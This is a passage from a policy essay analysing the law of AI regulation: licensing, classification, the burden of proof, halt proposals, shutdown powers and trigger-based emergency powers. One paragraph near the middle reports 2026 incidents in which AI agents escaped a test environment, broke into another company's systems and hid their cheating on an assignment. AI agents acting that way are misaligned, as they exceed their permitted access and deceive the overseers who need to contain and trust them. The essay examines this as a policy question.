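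Companies also have a weaker claim to privacy than people do. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy. A company has no family or intimate life to expose, and the law gives it privileges that justify some public oversight. The European Court of Human Rights is more protective. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it applied Article 8 to business premises and ruled against France because competition inspectors had raided them without a judge's approval. It still accepted that the state may interfere more with businesses than with homes.

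The argument does not extend to employees and customers whose messages an inspector may find on a developer's servers. Routine inspections should therefore cover the model, its test results and its security, and officials should need specific grounds to read anything personal.

### Licences and secret research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two stronger measures. A licensing system would require government approval before a developer trained a model, published it or offered it to customers. Classification would make some AI research secret. Mark and Scher consider both sound policies but expect legal challenges. They think Congress would have to clearly authorise either one because no agency has the power now.

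The First Amendment may protect some of what licensing would restrict. Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which an academic challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish his encryption program. He won because source code can communicate ideas to people, although the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts, by the same reasoning, to protect the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers read and discuss, but not its weights, the trillions of numbers that control its output.

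If courts treat models as speech, a licensing system would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A test that penalised particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, might also face strict scrutiny, though Mark and Scher think it could survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

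They recommend that licences expire unless renewed, so that developers are not entitled to keep them indefinitely. This sunset clause applies to the company's permission instead of the government's power, and it suits a technology whose risks change quickly. But regulators should have a deadline for deciding on renewals, or they could close a business by waiting. A developer would normally get a hearing before losing its licence. In an emergency the hearing could come afterwards, as it did when Chicago seized spoiled poultry in a case the Supreme Court decided in 1908.

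Mark and Scher argue that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow, and they want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of the process. White House review can take 90 days at each of two stages, public comment adds months, and approval of a new reporting form can take 208 days. The delay is a problem, but public comment is also how outsiders learn what an agency plans and suggest less intrusive alternatives. Congress could let urgent rules take effect at once and expire after six months unless the agency has completed the normal procedure.

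Classification is much harder to justify. A government that forbids publication in advance imposes a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers and lost. Mark and Scher take from that case a standard that requires proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

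The closest precedent for AI is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government used the Act to seek an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge granted the order, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative AI risks would meet the same standard.

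A broad system of secret AI research would probably fail on suitability too. People can copy an AI method and try it on rented machines, whereas building a bomb requires rare materials as well as knowledge. Secrecy would also keep independent researchers from finding mistakes in safety work.

Voluntary restraint is a milder alternative, and physicists have used it successfully. Before the United States had an atomic secrecy law, Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers on nuclear fission. One withheld finding was that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured it wrongly and turned to heavy water, but they could not get enough of it. Researchers will not always cooperate, especially when a discovery is worth billions of dollars. But a government that wants to suppress a paper should first ask the authors to delay it or omit the dangerous details. If they refuse,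 a court order covering only those details, with an expiry date, would intrude far less than a law that classified a whole field.

### Who has to prove what

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing would instead make the developer show that its model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do.

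There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the government, as the Siracusa Principles do for any restriction on rights. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so if developers bore that burden, a regulator could refuse almost any application. Officials also have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from delaying a useful one. And licences can protect established companies from competition, as the German judges suspected Bavaria's pharmacy rules of doing in 1958.

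One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the engineers, while the government may know only what they tell it. Developers also profit from the release, while others may bear the harm. If the harm would be irreversible, waiting until it is imminent leaves almost no time to prevent it.

The right standard of proof depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that blocking a safe model for a few months costs $500 million, and releasing a dangerous one causes $50 billion in damage. Blocking has the lower expected cost when the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

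*p* × 50 billion > (1 − *p*) × 500 million

which is true whenever *p* is above about 1%. A court that required the government to show that danger was more likely than not would allow the release of a model with a 40% chance of causing the damage. These figures are invented, and the formula is easy to abuse, since anyone can imagine a harm large enough to make a tiny probability decisive. Gostin's requirement that a risk be significant and more than speculative guards against that.

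The word "imminent" is the weakest part of Anthropic's proposal. The Siracusa Principles reserve an imminence test for emergencies in which a state suspends human rights, and delaying a commercial product is a much smaller intrusion. A model that could help someone build a weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone uses it to build one.

Legislators can divide the burden of proof between developers and regulators. The law could require a developer to run specified tests and submit the results before release, because only the developer can easily produce them. If the results showed a significant risk, a regulator could delay the release for a few weeks, but would then have to persuade a judge that the risk was real and that milder measures, such as restricting access to the dangerous capability, would not be enough. A developer that refused to run the tests could not use the lack of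 evidence in its defence.

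## Proposals to halt advanced AI development

Some proposals would stop everyone from building more capable AI, perhaps for decades. That is a much heavier burden than a regulator imposes by delaying one company's model for a few weeks. Supporters of these proposals fear human extinction or something close to it, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

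In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes or force one another to cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

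Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove those materials from circulation, and the threat of punishment would not deter someone willing to die, so governments would have to catch every bomber in advance. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output.

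Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and says the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that it is. He does not say whether that case outweighs the dangers. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but a few people could cause one if each were able to destroy a city.

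### A draft international agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

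- forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP
- forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility
- find existing AI chips and track new ones
- forbid research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the agreement

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. To enforce the research ban, governments would use intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that refused to take part would face export controls and sanctions, and coalition members could ultimately use other means to disrupt their projects.

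These limits would affect far more people than current laws do. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 10^22 about $14,000, so a university laboratory could need international approval for an ordinary experiment. The limit on chips is better targeted, because sixteen chips at the speed assumed in those estimates would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations but nearly five years to perform 10^24.

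### The Ban Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

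The summary's very broad definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. A person facing 20 years in prison needs to know which systems the law covers, so this definition would probably fail the legal-basis step. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

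### Shutdown powers in Britain

British proposals have concentrated on emergencies, though the campaign group ControlAI has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that would prohibit superintelligence outright. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The amendment, Sobel (2026), *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister use this power if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk.

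Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. The amendment would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need equipment and secure communications for receiving a shutdown order, and would have to practise carrying one out.

The draft does not limit how long a shutdown may last or require the minister to consider a milder step, such as disconnecting one system. It gives operators an express right to go to the High Court when officials act against a suspected breach of the preparation rules, but not when officials order a shutdown. It applies only to AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it might not cover a model that escaped while its developer was still testing it.

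In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, quotes the Cabinet Office saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The following month the government proposed its own clause on AI and cyber security. The clause aims to prevent repeated AI security incidents, and secondary legislation will set out the details, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

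### When the numbers swamp the balance

Balancing is meant to stop a government from imposing a large burden for a small benefit. It works badly when the possible harm is the death of everyone. A measure that cuts the chance of killing 8 billion people by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Almost any intrusion looks small compared with 8,000 deaths. Suppose a government claimed that locking up 10,000 AI researchers for a year would reduce the risk by the equivalent of 8,000 deaths. The researchers would lose 10,000 years of liberty. If each person saved had 40 years left to live, the measure would preserve 320,000 years of life. It would pass the balancing step by 32 to 1 without anyone having to show that any of the researchers had done anything dangerous.

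The case for Bostrom's tags depends heavily on how much they are estimated to reduce risk. At $140 per person, a one-in-a-million reduction costs $140 million per expected life saved, far more than governments normally pay for safety. A reduction of one in 10,000 costs $1.4 million, which is low by the same standard. No one can estimate the effect of universal surveillance on human survival accurately enough to distinguish these cases, so an advocate can always choose the figure that supports their position. Including future generations makes the problem worse, because it multiplies the stakes without improving the estimate.

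### Evidence for the probability

One reply is to require evidence for the estimates before multiplying them. Gostin's rule against acting on speculative risks would exclude a one-in-a-million reduction in risk that someone had simply assumed.

Supporters of a halt base their case on sizeable risks, not tiny ones. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and say many experts put the risk at about that level. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

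These figures are good evidence that informed people are worried, but they are much weaker as measurements of the risk, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

Containment failures in 2026 provide less speculative evidence. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents were looking for answers to an assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that it broke the rules. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. These incidents show that developers cannot always contain their own systems.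 That is enough to justify mandatory incident reports and stricter isolation during tests, though it does not show that a system could permanently overpower humanity.

A government also needs evidence that its measure would work. A ban that leaves a 10% risk of extinction at 10% saves nobody. A ban claimed to reduce the risk by one in a million could even increase it, for example by driving research to less careful developers who work in secret.

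### Suitability and necessity first

A court that checks suitability and necessity before balancing can reject many intrusions without having to put a price on extinction.

The British government's objection to a kill switch was about suitability. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This argument defeats the case for the power as protection against foreign superintelligence, but it is a poor objection to a power to stop an AI system in a British data centre from damaging British hospitals, which was closer to what Sobel proposed.

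The same problem affects any halt by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Ban Act would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would not depend on them. The ban's suitability is therefore doubtful unless other countries follow.

On necessity, Scher and colleagues make a serious case against less intrusive alternatives to restricting research. If a treaty limited only training compute, developers could keep improving their algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually a home computer might be enough, and monitoring home computers would be far more intrusive than restricting the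 work of several thousand researchers now.

That argument is strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence anywhere until scientists agree that it is safe. But that aim nearly restates the halt itself, and Canadian judges would distrust an aim defined so narrowly. If the aim is to avoid an AI catastrophe, licensing and compulsory testing are also alternatives. Scher and colleagues reply that regulators do not know how to recognise a safe superintelligence. They are right for now, but this justifies a halt only at the point where tests are no longer informative, and nobody knows where that point is.

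The proposed length is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for one lasting decades in case safety research takes longer. A five-year agreement that governments could renew would intrude less and still allow a longer halt.

Universal surveillance fails the necessity step for AI at present. Training a dangerous model still takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments can monitor the chips instead of the whole population. Bostrom makes a similar point about biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone.

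### Thomsen's case for necessity alone

In *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, Thomsen (2019) argues that a theory of justified surveillance needs only a necessity condition. He defines surveillance as proportional if it does at least as much good as harm, compared with no surveillance.

In his example, police hunting a serial killer ask a court for permission to put hidden cameras and microphones in every public space in the city. Preventing more murders might well outweigh that intrusion, so the plan could be proportional. But detectives have already narrowed the search to a handful of suspects and could follow them instead. The court should therefore refuse, even if the plan would do more good than harm.

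Thomsen's version of necessity compares all the options and permits only the one with the best balance of good over harm. Because doing nothing is one of those options, an option that beats every alternative must also beat doing nothing, which is all that proportionality requires. He would keep the simpler comparison with doing nothing as a quick filter for plainly excessive plans.

This account of the serial killer case is convincing, but it still requires balancing. Courts usually ask whether an equally effective measure would intrude less, while Thomsen also accepts a milder measure that is slightly less effective. Someone must then decide how much effectiveness to give up for how much privacy.

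His approach still improves the argument about AI, because it makes a government justify each additional intrusion separately. Suppose that tracking chips would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3%, and that adding surveillance of every citizen would cut it to 2.9%. Supporters of surveillance would have to show that the further 0.1-point reduction was real and worth the loss of everyone's privacy, and could not claim credit for the whole fall from 5%. But with 8 billion lives at stake, 0.1 points is still 8 million expected deaths, so the number of lives can outweigh the loss of privacy in this comparison too.

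### Counting the risk of tyranny

The multiplication also leaves out catastrophes that the measure itself might cause. A government able to watch everyone could make itself impossible to remove. If permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million and raised the chance of tyranny by two in a million would have no net benefit.

Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He leaves it to others to estimate how large these risks are, so his paper provides only one side of the proportionality calculation.

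Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarianism but think the current path is worse, since one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That danger is real, but it arises only if developers learn to control such a system, and their main argument is that developers probably will not. Control by a few people and loss of control are alternative outcomes, so a fair estimate should weight each by its probability. Chip tracking gives a government much less power over ordinary people than Bostrom's tags would. The compulsory interviews worry me less than their lack of an end date.

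### Precaution on both sides

Supporters of a halt often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and medical ethics. As Thomsen summarises it, there is strong reason to avoid an act if some of its possible outcomes are very bad, their probabilities are unknown and its benefits are comparatively small. The principle does not require probability estimates, so those who apply it do not have to invent them.

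Critics have long struggled to find a useful version of the precautionary principle. A weak version amounts to little more than advice to be careful, while a strong one forbids a vast range of ordinary activities, since almost anything could conceivably end in disaster. Thomsen cites the philosopher Martin Peterson, who has argued that the principle is incoherent.

The principle also fits advanced AI badly. Its last condition may not hold, because the possible benefits of the technology, such as new medicines, are large. A worldwide halt with intrusive inspections could also end very badly, for example in tyranny or in war over enforcement. Because the principle would rule out both the technology and the means of stopping it, it gives governments no guidance. It is more useful as a reason to favour steps that a later government can reverse.

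### An expiry date for a growing danger

A sunset clause suits emergency powers in an epidemic because the danger usually passes. The danger from AI may grow instead, so a power with a sunset clause could expire when a country most needs it.

This objection is weak because a growing danger should also produce more evidence for renewal. A more serious problem is that legislatures sometimes fail to renew a power for reasons unrelated to the evidence, as Congress did with Section 702. A lapse of a few months in a surveillance programme loses some intelligence, but a similar lapse in a halt could let someone train a dangerous model that nobody could reliably destroy afterwards.

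A legislature could reduce that risk by voting on renewal a year before the expiry date, to leave time to resolve a deadlock. It could also set different dates for different powers. A chip register might need renewal only every five years, while the power to question researchers could expire after one.

### Building the capacity early

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes several developments that would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse. For example, chips may spread to places where nobody can find them, and better algorithms remain available once they are published.

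The most serious concern is the creation of a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett also thinks that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so waiting for a clear signal could mean acting too late.

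He does not call for an immediate halt. He wants governments to:

- track AI chips and require new ones to report their location
- keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places
- develop ways to verify what chips are doing
- make developers report capabilities and incidents
- begin exchanging information with rival states

LawAI defends a similar strategy, which it calls "radical optionality". Governments would quickly build institutions, sources of information and legal powers, but avoid heavy regulation for now.

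A surveillance system carries risks even when it is not in use. Bostrom quotes a warning about cameras that a government installs in every home but switches on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the rules for years, but a later government that ignored them would still have the cameras. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". Israel's phone tracking is a real example on a smaller scale, since a database built to fight terrorism was already available when ministers wanted to trace infections.

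Bostrom answers that a system designed calmly, with safeguards, might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the system. The Patriot Act supports his point about panic, but Israeli officials secretly built their database in ordinary times.

The case for early preparation is much stronger for some capacities than for others. A government that wanted to persecute its critics would gain little from a register of large chip clusters but a great deal from a network of cameras in homes. Some of Barnett's measures need more caution than he gives them. He would require chips to prove their location in order to function, so whoever controls the checks could disable a customer's computers. A government could start with location reports that cannot disable the chips. Barnett would also limit small buyers'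 direct purchases of chips, which would leave them dependent on a few cloud companies.

### Powers that wait for an event

A legislature can pass a law in advance that grants a power only when a defined event occurs. The public then has time to debate the safeguards, and nobody bears the main burden until there is some evidence of danger.

| Measure | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
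| German curfew law of 2021 | More than 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people for three days | Five working days below 100, or 30 June |
| Sobel's amendment | A minister's reasonable belief in an AI emergency | No time limit; the operator must complete a review before restarting |
| Ban Act pause | Passage of the law | A new agency with rules and model reviews in place |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Agreement among the member states | A judgment that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

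The German law is the best model, because anyone could check the infection rate and a fixed date applied in any case. The Ban Act's pause would end with an event that the government controls, so an administration hostile to AI could prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, and a friendly one could end it with weak rules. A separate bill that Sanders (2026) introduced in March is vaguer. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and people could dispute indefinitely whether a law met that description.

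LawAI offers a more precise kind of trigger, under which a rule takes effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. Its example is a ban on exporting models with certain dangerous capabilities. The ban would begin a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. This condition would protect small companies from expensive compliance. But LawAI admits that nothing in the example forces the secretary to make this finding. A dangerous model could also appear before there is a cheap test for it.

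Any trigger for a halt can come too late. A power to shut down AI systems only after an attack may help contain a system that has damaged one network, but it cannot undo the release of a model that thousands of people have copied. Barnett also doubts that dangerous capabilities can be measured reliably, which would make a reliable trigger hard to write. Legislators could specify several warning signs, such as a containment failure or a model passing a set test of automating AI research, and let any one of them start a temporary pause.

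Powers to gather information need to be in force all the time, because without them officials cannot recognise the events that would justify a halt. The powers to stop training or close a data centre can be withheld until such an event occurs. An independent body should be able to confirm that it has occurred, so that a minister can neither invent an emergency nor ignore one. In an extreme emergency the minister could act before this confirmation, as health officers do with infectious patients, but the order should lapse within 72 hours unless a judge extends it.
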